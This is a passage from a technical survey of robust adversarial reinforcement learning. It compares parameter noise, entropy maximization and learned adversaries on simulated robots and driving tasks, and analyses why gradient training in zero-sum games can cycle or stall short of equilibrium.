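Their method adds random noise to every update of the policy's parameters $\theta$:

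$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma_t\,\xi_t.$$

The first two terms are an ordinary gradient step of size $\eta$. In the last term, $\xi_t$ is a random Gaussian vector, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much it perturbs the parameters. In the DDPG experiments, the noise halved about every 14,000 updates. The full method adds the same kind of noise to the adversary's parameters, for reasons related to mixed strategies.

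In the one-player version, Kamalaruban and colleagues set the adversary's strength to zero. What remains is plain DDPG with noisy updates, maximizing the ordinary nominal return. They explain its robustness by treating the noisy updates as a way of drawing policies from a distribution $p$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}[J(\theta)] + \lambda H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, and $\lambda$ sets how much spread is worth. The solution gives each $\theta$ a probability proportional to $e^{J(\theta)/\lambda}$. Large regions of good policies then win over small regions of slightly better ones. With $\lambda = 5$, for example, a region of policies that earn 95 receives 3.7 times the probability of a region that earns 100, if it is ten times as large. This is smoothing again, but in the space of network parameters instead of actions.

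They tested eight MuJoCo tasks: the walker, hopper, half-cheetah, ant, swimmer, humanoid, inverted pendulum and a reaching arm. They trained each method five times for 500,000 steps with standard masses and friction, then changed both in the tests. For comparison, they trained the noisy version of Tessler and colleagues' game in two ways without adding noise to the parameters. Ordinary gradient descent-ascent moves the protagonist's parameters up the gradient of the return and the adversary's down it, while Extra-Adam computes a look-ahead step before each update.

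The one-player version with parameter noise performed as well as or better than these methods, although its objective did not include robustness. Kamalaruban and colleagues also report that it did no worse than their own two-player method, so they saw no clear benefit from an adversary once the updates were noisy. They present their results as curves and heat maps without a table of scores, so the size of any difference is hard to judge.

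The settings that worked best also suggest that the adversary and the noise can partly replace each other. Kamalaruban and colleagues tried four starting levels of parameter noise, from 0.00001 to 0.01, for each task:

| Task | Best noise level with an adversary | Best noise level without one |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Ant | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
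| Swimmer | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Reaching arm | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Humanoid | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The highest noise level was best in five of the eight tasks without an adversary and in two with one. The hopper task showed the opposite pattern. With only five runs per setting, some of the levels that came out best may have done so by chance. The two-player method also took more noisy steps per update as training progressed.

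The tuning is a more serious problem. For each task, Kamalaruban and colleagues tried 24 settings of the method with parameter noise (four levels of parameter noise combined with six of action noise), but only six settings of the methods without it. If all the settings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 24 would still beat the best of six by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. They don't say whether they ran new tests after choosing the settings, which would have removed this advantage.

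Kamalaruban and colleagues also present the inverted pendulum as a case where their method succeeds and Tessler and colleagues' method failed. The comparison is not direct, because the reported failure was with the probabilistic version and they used the noisy version.

The tests covered changed masses, changed friction and noisy actions, but did not include a new adversary trained against each finished policy. The results therefore show that parameter noise can help as much as an adversary when the physics changes. This is the benefit that matters most for moving from simulation to a real robot. Whether parameter noise also protects against disturbances chosen to do harm remains untested in these results.

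### A proof that randomness can give worst-case robustness

So far noise and the worst case have been rival explanations, but Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a link between them. They studied entropy-maximizing reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for acting unpredictably as well as for doing the task. Soft actor-critic is the best-known example. Its objective is

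$$J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; P, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) + c\,H_\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $H_\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the entropy of the policy's choice in state $s_t$ and $c$ is its weight. The proof uses $c = 1$.

Intuitively, a policy with many ways to do a task is hard to stop. Eysenbach and Levine trained two policies to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The entropy-maximizing policy used many routes, some of which still worked.

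Their main theorem says that training in the nominal environment with a modified reward $\bar r$ raises a lower bound on the worst case under the original reward:

$$\min_{\tilde P \in \tilde{\mathcal{P}}(\pi)} J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; \tilde P, r) \;\ge\; T\,\exp\!\left(J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; P, \bar r)\right).$$

The modified reward is

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s_t, a_t) + H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

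The logarithm makes the learner cautious, because a fall in reward from 2 to 1 lowers the objective as much as a fall from 100 to 50. The second term favors states where the outcome is already random, since those are harder for an adversary to exploit. A corollary gives the same lower bound on the plain return, without the entropy bonus, if the adversary may also alter the reward within a similar limit.

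The set $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}(\pi)$ contains transition rules whose average deviation from the nominal one stays within a limit, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. With finitely many actions, this limit is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode. A more random policy therefore has a guarantee against a larger set of changes.

The theorem does not explain all the robustness seen in practice. Users normally apply entropy-maximizing methods to the reward they care about, but the guarantee requires the modified reward. Computing the modified reward can require knowledge of the dynamics. The bound may also be far below the true worst case, so the policy that maximizes it need not be the maximin policy. The set of allowed changes depends on the policy and uses an unusual measure of distance, so a designer can't easily tell whether it includes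 a torso that is 20% heavier. Eysenbach and Levine say it is unknown how this set relates to the sets in H-infinity control.

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments support the link between entropy and robustness. On Tessler and colleagues' tests with changed masses, an entropy-maximizing learner with a large entropy weight did at least as well as both action-robust methods, averaged over five runs. The action-robust methods build on DDPG, so this is also a comparison between different learners. In a peg-insertion task, Eysenbach and Levine used an optimizer to find the worst shift of the hole for each policy. The entropy-maximizing policy and the comparison policy both almost always succeeded with small shifts, but only the entropy-maximizing policy kept working when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimeters. This test is more relevant here than the changed masses because the shifts were chosen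 to be the worst case, and entropy maximization still did better without using an adversary in training.

In a navigation task with penalized regions, adding fixed-size noise to an ordinary policy helped it get around a new obstacle but also made it stray into those regions. The entropy-maximizing policy, by contrast, acted precisely near the penalized regions and more randomly elsewhere. A control run with fixed-size noise could therefore understate how much randomness can help.

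### Random and learned disturbances on the same schedule

The best evidence for worst-case opposition comes from a driving simulator, where *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) trained cars on a speedway called Michigan. The learner saw camera images and chose among nine combinations of steering and acceleration.

All the cars first learned to drive without disturbances for 550,000 steps, because a car that met an adversary from the start never earned any reward. After that, for one step after every ten of the car's own, the action was either random or chosen by a learned adversary, depending on the run. The learner, the available actions and the schedule were the same in both cases, so the random runs serve as a control with disturbances of the same size.

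Pan and colleagues recorded a penalty of 2.5 for a step in which the car was damaged or stuck. The scores are averages per episode, so $-2.5$ corresponds to one such step:

| Disturbance in training | Test without disturbances | Test with random actions | Test with a learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Learned adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
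| Random actions, risk-averse car | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Learned adversary, risk-averse car | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In the test without disturbances, random actions helped slightly more than an adversary did. This is expected if the gains come from exploration or variety, and it fits the argument that preparing for the worst case cannot improve performance when there are no disturbances.

In the disturbed tests, training with an adversary helped clearly more than training with random actions. Against a learned adversary, training with random actions improved the score by 0.4, and adversarial training improved it by 1.5. Adversarial training also did better in the test with random actions, even though the randomly trained car had been trained on exactly that disturbance, a result we would not expect if the gains came from varied data alone.

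Pan and colleagues explain that a crash usually takes several deliberate actions in one direction. If a third of the possible actions steer right, the probability that five random actions in a row all steer right is 1 in 243, whereas an adversary can choose that sequence whenever it would cause a crash. A car trained against random actions would rarely have experienced such an attack.

Each car had ten estimates of the value of every action, and the risk-averse cars avoided actions on which the estimates disagreed. With random disturbances, risk aversion made the car outperform the adversarially trained one in the first two tests, but it barely helped against an adversary. In the linear example, a risk-averse protagonist facing pure noise learned exactly the same gain as one facing an adversary, but the two approaches had different effects on the cars. One reason may be that disagreement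 among value estimates measures the learner's uncertainty rather than the spread of possible returns.

The table gives the average of the best scores but not how much they vary between runs. Pan and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new adversary against each finished car, so the adversarially trained car may have been tested against an adversary it had already trained with. They also never changed the car's weight or the road's grip, so their result supports worst-case preparation as protection against hostile actions but doesn't show whether it helps with different physics.

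*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) tested policies against newly trained adversaries, using ten random seeds for each policy. Training with a single adversary, as in the 2017 method, made policies relatively robust to random noise in their actions. Training with a group of adversaries worked better against the new adversaries. If training with a single adversary mainly prepared policies for the worst case, its advantage should have been clearest against the new adversaries.

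### When are two disturbances the same size?

A random disturbance can be much weaker on average than an adversary with the same force limit. If the limit is 100 newtons, an adversary that always uses full strength pushes with 100 newtons, while a random force drawn uniformly between $-100$ and $100$ has a typical (root-mean-square) size of only 58 newtons. Learned adversaries tend to jump between extremes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, found this with attacks on a four-legged robot and had to penalize the adversary's network to get smoother attacks.

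Disturbances of the same size can also differ greatly in the harm they do, depending on their direction, especially when there are many numbers to disturb. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained a half-cheetah against errors in its observations. One attack shifted the observation in the direction that most reduced the estimated value of the chosen action. Another shifted it by the same distance in a random direction. The half-cheetah observes 17 numbers, so a random shift typically has about a quarter ($1/\sqrt{17}$) of its length along the harmful direction, and half the time it points the helpful way.

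This experiment does not supply the missing control. All the attacks altered what the policy observed and left the forces and the physics unchanged. The "uniform" training in the main comparison used random attack strengths but harmful directions, so it was not a random-noise condition. Schott and colleagues also trained with random directions, using three runs per setting, but they drew conclusions about how to set the strength of an attack and did not rank random directions against harmful ones.

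A third difference is that an adversary can keep pushing in the same direction. Over 100 steps, independent one-unit pushes in random directions typically add up to about 10 units, while steady pushes in one direction add up to 100. Holding a random push for longer closes some of this gap. Shi and colleagues compared their learned attack with standard tests for legged robots, including a constant push in a random direction and full-strength pushes that changed direction every two seconds.

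Their robot, ANYmal, had to walk forward at 0.4 meters per second while an adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. A policy trained with random forces of up to 100 newtons survived larger pushes than one trained without them, but it still failed against a learned adversary with the same limit. We would expect random training to fall short in this way if the gains come from preparing for the worst case, and ANYmal is a more realistic robot than the planar walkers of 2017.

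Adversarial training also left weaknesses. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the policy further against an adversary that could push sideways in only one direction. When they let a new adversary push both ways, the robot fell again, mostly to pushes from the side it had not practiced. A policy can fail against a strong new adversary after either kind of training, so the useful measure is how much force each policy can withstand before the robot falls.

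### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would include training with no disturbance, with independent random pushes, and with a learned adversary. Each kind of training would use the same learner, the same number of protagonist updates and simulator steps, and the same amount of tuning.

The most informative control would be to record an adversary's pushes in one training run and replay them in another. The replayed pushes would have the same strength, directions and persistence as the originals, but would not respond to the robot's state. If replay works as well as a live adversary, the benefit comes from varied data. If the live adversary does better, its ability to find the protagonist's weak points matters.

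Another run would use the adversary in the learning updates but not in the simulator, as Tessler and colleagues did, to measure the effect of smoothing. It would also be worth training with random pushes while giving extra weight to the worst episodes, since an ordinary random control doesn't emphasize bad outcomes.

Each trained policy would then be tested in the nominal environment, with changed masses and friction, under random pushes, and against a new adversary trained against that policy alone. The tests need to be separate because the answer may differ between them. In Pan and colleagues' results, training with random disturbances was enough for the undisturbed test but fell well short against an adversary.

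Pan and colleagues have come closest to running this experiment, because they matched the learner, the actions and the timing of the disturbances. Tessler and colleagues separated data from updates, and Kamalaruban and colleagues included a comparison with noise and no adversary. None of them trained a walking robot with random forces and with adversarial forces of the same size and then changed its mass and friction, the test on which the 2017 claim of robustness rests.

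## Why can gradient training miss the maximin policy?

The goal of adversarial training is an equilibrium, because the protagonist's policy in an equilibrium is a maximin policy. Gradient training can fail to reach one even when the gradients are exact and each player has only one number to learn. We can see exactly what goes wrong in games that small.

### Wind from either side

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary produces wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the same side, the robot learns to push against it and may become unstable once the wind stops.

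A game with a single decision illustrates the problem. The protagonist chooses a lean $u$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the wind $w$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The reward is $-(u+w)^2$, so the protagonist does best when its lean cancels the wind.

| Lean | Reward if $w=+1$ | Reward if $w=-1$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u=-1$ | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| $u=0$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $u=+1$ | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The worst-case reward for a lean $u$ is $-(1+|u|)^2$, so the maximin policy is to stand upright, which guarantees a reward of at least $-1$. But no pure equilibrium exists. If the wind is $+1$, the protagonist's best response is to lean to $-1$, and the adversary's best response is then to reverse the wind.

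Suppose the players take turns learning their best reply to the other's fixed policy. The protagonist learns $u=-1$ against $w=+1$ and gets a reward of 0. The adversary then switches to $w=-1$, and the reward drops to $-4$. The protagonist learns $u=+1$, the adversary switches back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Wherever training stops, the final protagonist's worst-case reward is $-4$, the lowest possible, even though it scored a perfect 0 against the last adversary it trained with.

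Now replace the adversary with a fair coin. The expected reward becomes

$$-\tfrac12(u+1)^2 - \tfrac12(u-1)^2 = -(u^2+1),$$

which is highest at $u=0$. Ordinary training against random wind therefore finds the maximin policy, and alternating best replies never do. A random-disturbance control would beat the learned adversary in this game, even in a test against a new adversary.

The fair coin works because the game is symmetric. If the penalty for $w=-1$ were three times as large, a fair coin would lead to $u=0.5$, with a worst case of $-2.25$. The maximin policy would be $u\approx0.27$, with a worst case of about $-1.61$. Averaging over the coin would reach that policy only if the coin gave $w=+1$ about 63% of the time. A designer who chooses the noise wouldn't know that probability in advance, but a good adversary would find it.

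Only the adversary needs a mixed strategy in this game. If the protagonist chose at random between the two leans that the cycle visits, it would earn $-2$ on average in either wind, which is worse than the $-1$ from standing upright. In the one-state example from Tessler and colleagues, by contrast, the protagonist had to randomize.

### Three ways to train the same adversary

Gradient steps are smaller than best replies, so they may settle in the middle, depending on what the adversary's parameter represents.

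Suppose first that the parameter is the wind itself, so $w$ can take any value between $-1$ and $1$. The slope of the reward is $-2(u+w)$ with respect to both $u$ and $w$. The protagonist moves up this slope and the adversary moves down it, so with small simultaneous steps $u$ falls at the same rate as $w$ rises. From $u=0$ and $w=0.1$, the wind rises to its limit of $1$ while the lean falls to $-0.9$. The lean then approaches $-1$, and both players stop.

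At $u=-1$ and $w=1$, the reward is 0 and its slope is zero for both players, so gradient updates move neither of them. This is the worst wind the adversary could have chosen, because against $u=-1$ the reward is $-(w-1)^2$, which has its maximum at $w=1$. Reversing the wind would lower the reward to $-4$, but a method that uses only the local slope won't find this move, because the slope is zero at a maximum just as it is at a minimum. If sampling noise pushes the wind slightly below $1$, the slope is no longer zero, and both players move slowly to the opposite corner, where the protagonist leans the other way and is just as fragile.

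Now let the parameter be the bias of a coin instead. If $q$ is the average wind, the expected reward is $-(u^2+2qu+1)$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $u$ by $-2\eta(u+q)$ and $q$ by $+2\eta u$. If $\eta$ is below one half, these steps spiral in to $u=q=0$. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance to that point roughly halves every eight steps.

| How the adversary learns | Outcome for the protagonist | Worst case |
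|---|---|---|
| Best reply in turns | Jumps between $u=-1$ and $u=+1$ | −4 |
| Gradient steps on the wind | Settles near $u=-1$ or $u=+1$ | −4 |
| Gradient steps on a coin's bias | Converges to $u=0$ | −1 |

All three rows have the same rewards, but they differ in which strategies the adversary can represent and how far it moves at a time.

### Circles and spirals

The coin version converges because of the $-u^2$ term in the protagonist's reward, which pulls the lean back towards zero. Without such a term, gradient descent-ascent doesn't converge even when the adversary can randomize.

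Matching pennies is the standard case. Each player shows heads or tails, and the protagonist wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Let $x$ be the protagonist's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let $y$ be the same quantity for the adversary. The expected reward is

$$f(x,y) = xy,$$

and the equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where both players flip fair coins. If the limits on $x$ and $y$ are ignored, simultaneous steps of size $\eta$ give

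$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding the two equations makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

So every step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, and the players spiral outwards for any positive step size $\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, they circle the equilibrium once every 63 steps and end each lap about 37% further away. Cutting the step size to $0.01$ reduces the growth to about 3% per lap, but a lap then takes 628 steps.

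Pinto and colleagues update the players in turns, which changes the outcome. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) analyses the same example for image generators, which also train one network against another. It proves that if $y$ responds to the new $x$ instead of the old one, the players stay within a bounded distance of the equilibrium but don't converge to it. This is because alternating steps never change $x^2+\eta xy+y^2$, which for $\eta$ below 2 confines the players to an ellipse. The protagonist's coin therefore swings between favouring heads and favouring tails indefinitely.

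The limit on the step size matters for the 2017 scheme, in which each player makes several updates while the other is frozen. In this game the slope for $x$ is $y$, which doesn't change while the adversary is frozen, so $N$ updates are equivalent to one update $N$ times as large. With $\eta=0.1$, blocks of 19 updates keep the players on an ellipse, but blocks of more than 20 move them further away each time. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives the corresponding limit for games $x^\top B y$ with many parameters as 2 divided by the largest singular value of $B$.

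#### Remedies for the circling

One remedy is to average all past $x$ and $y$. Under alternating steps, this average converges to the equilibrium, with an error proportional to $1/(\eta t)$ after $t$ steps. Under simultaneous steps, the spiral grows so fast that the average also diverges.

Averaging is harder to apply to neural networks. In matching pennies, $x$ is a probability, so averaging $x$ averages the strategies. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behavior. A designer would have to keep the old policies and choose among them at random, but designers usually keep only the last one.

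Another remedy, called extrapolation or the extragradient method, takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, and applies them from the original point. Gidel and colleagues show that this multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, so the players spiral inwards for any $\eta$ below 1. They do so slowly, and with $\eta=0.1$ they take about 140 steps to halve the distance, as many as simultaneous steps take to double it.

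Regularization adds a pull towards zero that the original gradients lack. If the shared objective becomes $xy-\frac{\mu}{2}x^2+\frac{\mu}{2}y^2$, both players are penalized for moving away from zero, and a simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\eta\mu)^2+\eta^2$. With $\mu=\eta=0.1$ this factor is 0.9901, the same as with extrapolation. The penalty does not move the equilibrium in this game, but it does in most games, so methods that need the original equilibrium reduce the penalty during training.

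### Stopping where there is no equilibrium

In the wind game both players could stop at a corner. Kamalaruban and colleagues constructed games in which they stop in the interior, on a whole curve of points that aren't equilibria. Their first example is

$$f(\theta,\omega)=\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega,$$

where the protagonist chooses $\theta$ to raise $f$ and the adversary chooses $\omega$ to lower it, both between $-2$ and $2$. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$. If $\theta=0$ the reward is 0 whatever the adversary does, and any other $\theta$ lets the adversary make the reward negative.

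The slopes are $\omega(2\theta\omega-1)$ for the protagonist and $\theta(2\theta\omega-1)$ for the adversary. Both are zero at the equilibrium and also on the curve $\theta\omega=0.5$, where the reward is $-0.25$. On that curve, the adversary is playing its best reply, but the protagonist could raise its reward by moving $\theta$ in either direction with $\omega$ fixed. A gradient step doesn't move $\theta$ because the slope there is zero.

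Kamalaruban and colleagues study what happens as the steps become vanishingly small, so that the parameters change continuously. The players then obey

$$\dot\theta=\omega(2\theta\omega-1), \qquad \dot\omega=-\theta(2\theta\omega-1).$$

If we multiply the first equation by $\theta$ and the second by $\omega$, then add them, the right-hand sides cancel. So $\theta^2+\omega^2$ stays constant, and the players move along a circle around the equilibrium. If they start with $\theta\omega$ above 0.5, $\theta\omega$ eventually falls to 0.5, where the motion stops. For instance, from $\theta=\omega=1$ they approach $\theta=1.37$ and $\omega=0.37$, where the reward is $-0.25$.

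The other starting points can't lead to the equilibrium, although the paper describes them as doing so. By the paper's own argument, the players stay at a fixed distance from $(0,0)$, so they never reach it. If they start less than 1 away, their circle never meets the curve and they keep circling forever. Close to the equilibrium, the term $\theta^2\omega^2$ is negligible, and the game is matching pennies with a minus sign.

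Simultaneous steps of fixed size give a worse result. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+\eta^2(2\theta\omega-1)^2$, which exceeds 1 everywhere except on the curve. A run that starts near the equilibrium therefore spirals outwards until it meets the curve, and stays there.

#### A policy that only looks robust

Reversing the sign gives the second example, $f=\theta\omega-\theta^2\omega^2$. The equilibrium and the false curve are unchanged, but now the adversary is the one stuck at its worst point. From $\theta=\omega=1$, training approaches $\theta=0.37$ and $\omega=1.37$, with a reward of $+0.25$.

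In this run, the adversary stopped improving while the protagonist earned more than the equilibrium value of 0. The protagonist still wasn't robust, because an adversary that played $\omega=-2$ would cut the reward to $-1.27$. The training return measures robustness only if the adversary has found its best reply, and an adversary can stop improving without having found it.

#### Second derivatives and noise

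Better step sizes don't solve the problem. Newton's method divides each player's slope by its second derivative, which a practical optimizer such as Adam can only approximate. In the first example it gives

$$\dot\theta=\theta-\frac{1}{2\omega}, \qquad \dot\omega=-\omega+\frac{1}{2\theta},$$

and from these $\frac{d}{dt}(\theta\omega)=0$. The product $\theta\omega$ keeps its starting value. It is zero at the equilibrium, so a run that starts with any other product never arrives.

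Kamalaruban and colleagues' own remedy is their parameter noise, applied to both players. On the false curve the slopes are zero, so the first noisy update is pure noise and usually knocks the players off the curve. The second update then combines more noise with a gradient step. If the noise in each parameter has variance $2\eta$, the expected product after the two updates is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_3\omega_3]=\tfrac12-4\eta^2\left(\eta(\theta_1^2+\omega_1^2)+14\eta^2\right).$$

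The product falls, which Kamalaruban and colleagues interpret as progress towards the equilibrium. But the drift is small. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\theta_1=\omega_1=0.71$, the expected product falls from 0.5 to 0.490, while the noise raises the expected squared distance from $(0,0)$ by at least $8\eta$, from 1 to 1.8 or more. The theorem proves that noise stops the players from resting on the curve, but not that it brings them to the equilibrium.

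Their simulations gave more encouraging results, using a step size of 0.1, much weaker noise, and an average over 50 noisy steps for each update. When they started far from the equilibrium, ordinary gradients and the extragradient method both got stuck on the curve, while the noisy method escaped after a few iterations. When they started close to it, the extragradient method tended to do better than ordinary gradients, as the matching-pennies calculation predicts. They expect noise to be a slight disadvantage in games without false stationary points.

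Kamalaruban and colleagues also argue that success becomes exponentially unlikely in large networks. They treat each difficult direction in the parameters as a separate two-number game in which training succeeds only from some starting points. If half of all starting points worked in each direction, training would succeed in all of ten directions about one time in a thousand. But the parameters of a real policy affect one another, and nobody has counted how many such directions a robot's training problem contains.

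### Linear games: a failure theorem and its limits

Systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs are more realistic. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, by Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), proves a theorem about them that can seem to rule out the whole approach.

In their games, each player controls part of a shared system and minimizes its own cost. They prove that if the players' policies keep the system stable and the starting states vary enough, the players are at a Nash equilibrium whenever all their gradients are zero. They also show that gradient steps may still lead away from an equilibrium. If the combined gradient pushes the players away from it in some directions and towards it in others, players that start at random nearby will almost surely miss it, however small their steps.

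To find out how common this is, Mazumdar and colleagues generated 1,000 random two-player games with a two-dimensional state for each setting of the costs and controls. Depending on the setting, between none and about a quarter of the games had such an equilibrium. In two of these games, they started the players within 0.25 of the equilibrium, and both times the players moved away and entered a stable cycle. The average policy over the cycle wasn't the equilibrium either.

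The theorem concerns general-sum games, in which one player's loss need not be the other's gain, so it doesn't apply to robust adversarial reinforcement learning in its usual zero-sum form. In a zero-sum game, each player's effect on the other's slope is equal and opposite, so the two effects cancel in the change in distance, as the cross terms did for $xy$. Near an equilibrium, only each player's effect on its own slope remains, and this pulls both players inwards. Mazumdar and colleagues note that convergence from nearby is therefore guaranteed in zero-sum linear games. If the adversary gets a bonus or penalty that doesn't enter the protagonist's reward, the game is no longer exactly zero-sum and this guarantee would no longer apply.

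Convergence from further away needs more conditions. In *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) proved such convergence for nested updates. Their method computes the protagonist's best reply to each adversary policy, then moves the adversary one step. If necessary, it then projects the adversary's policy back into a permitted region to keep the system stable.

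That proof assumes that, at equilibrium, the state cost minus the penalty on the adversary's disturbance is positive. This excludes some ordinary problems, including the linear example with growth factor 2.7, where the difference was $-0.62$. Bu and colleagues later removed both the assumption and the projection. Their proof also works with either player in the outer loop, as long as training starts from suitable stabilizing policies. None of these results covers the single alternating updates that made the linear example unstable.

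### Games with finitely many states

Convergence theory has advanced quickly for zero-sum Markov games with finite sets of states and actions, where a policy is a table of probabilities. But plain gradient methods can still cycle or behave chaotically, even in games with a single state, as Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*.

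Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that regularized policy gradients, with either nested or alternating updates, reach an approximate equilibrium. The number of samples grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the accuracy required. The proof assumes that an episode has some chance of starting in any state, and the bounds get worse as the smallest of these chances shrinks. A simulated walker normally starts upright and near rest, so episodes never start in most of its states. Kalogiannis and colleagues also state that no known algorithm efficiently solves smooth max-min problems without additional structure.

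The method in *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) converges much faster by doing more work in each round. It evaluates the current pair of policies exactly, then solves a small regularized game in every state to update both players at once. Without regularization, the method can cycle. With a regularization penalty that shrinks on a fixed schedule, the error falls by a constant factor per round, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.99$, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000.

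#### Guarantees for the final policy

Many older results guarantee only that an average or mixture of all past policies approaches equilibrium, not that the last policy does. In matching pennies, for example, the average converges while the players keep circling the equilibrium. Pinto and colleagues, like nearly everyone who trains robots, keep the last policy.

Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, proved a guarantee for the current policies at every step. Each player sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and the two learn from one continuous run. Zhang measures error by the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by each switching to a best reply. The gap shrinks at the rate $t^{-1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. The previous best rate under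 the same conditions was slightly slower than $t^{-1/9}$, at which halving the gap takes more than 500 times as many steps.

The proof requires a uniform hitting time, meaning that whatever the two players do, the system must get from any state to any other within a bounded expected number of steps. Robots violate this because a walker whose policy is to stand still never reaches a running gait, and one that has fallen may never get up.

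Even where the condition holds, the bound is far from practical. It contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-9/4}$, which is about 32,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return can be at most 100. To guarantee a gap of 1, training would need around $10^{18}$ steps, and that ignores the bound's other factors. The benchmark runs by Chen and colleagues lasted two million steps. The algorithm may be much faster than this upper bound suggests, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for runs of normal length.

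*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) proves that alternating gradient descent-ascent finds an approximate equilibrium between neural-network players with high probability if each network has two layers, is wide enough and starts from suitable Gaussian random weights. The game must also be "hidden convex-concave", meaning that if the players could choose their networks' outputs directly, one would face a single valley and the other a single hill. The wind game with $w$ as the adversary's output does not meet this condition, because the adversary gains by moving towards either extreme. An adversary has the same kind of choice when a robot can fall to the left or to the right.

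### What deep training adds

The proofs for nested updates assume that one player finds its best reply before the other moves. In deep training, the adversary gets a limited number of updates and may stop at a poor strategy, as in the example with a reward of $+0.25$. The protagonist then improves against a disturbance that isn't its worst case.

Each learner's target also moves whenever the other learner changes. For algorithms that learn from stored experience, the effect depends on what they store. Kamalaruban and colleagues store the blended action that the robot executed, so old records stay correct after the adversary changes. If the adversary applies outside forces and the critic doesn't receive them as an input, old records describe physics that no longer applies. Such records could occasionally help, as in the wind game, where a critic that learned equally from old records of both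 winds would estimate the average reward and lead the protagonist to $u=0$.

The third problem is that ordinary policy networks can represent only some mixed strategies. In continuous control, a policy usually outputs either a single action or the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which it draws a new action at every step. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that neither kind of policy can represent a strong, persistent wind that might come from either side. If the bell curve is narrow, the wind is predictable and the protagonist learns to counteract it. A wide curve makes the wind change direction from step to step, so its effects mostly cancel out.

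In principle, the protagonist could still become robust to persistent wind. If it reached the equilibrium of a fully observed Markov game, its guarantee would hold against every adversary, including one that picked a direction at the start and kept to it. The restriction matters because training tends to produce a protagonist suited to the adversaries it has faced. Vinitsky and colleagues address this by training against a population of adversaries, so different members can push in different directions.

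#### What experiments have and haven't shown

The cycles, spirals and false stationary points provably occur in small games. The evidence that they cause the failures in deep robust training is much weaker. Tanabe and colleagues blamed non-convergence for their poor results with alternating training, but low returns alone don't establish the cause.

In Kamalaruban and colleagues' robot experiments, noisy updates in the two-player game gave better robustness to changed masses than ordinary gradient descent-ascent or Extra-Adam. Extra-Adam's look-ahead step prevents the circling in matching pennies, so it should have done about as well as noisy updates if circling were the only obstacle. False stationary points would explain why noise helped more. But noisy updates worked just as well without an adversary, when there is no game to solve, so their benefit may have nothing to do with equilibria.

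To test directly for cycling, researchers could save both players at regular intervals and play every saved protagonist against every saved adversary. If training cycles, a late protagonist will beat the adversary saved at the same time but lose to some much earlier one, and the pattern will repeat. If training makes steady progress, late protagonists will do at least as well as early ones against every saved adversary. Kamalaruban and colleagues tested only final policies, which can show that a policy is fragile but not whether cycling is the cause.

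## Is a policy trained against one adversary robust to others?

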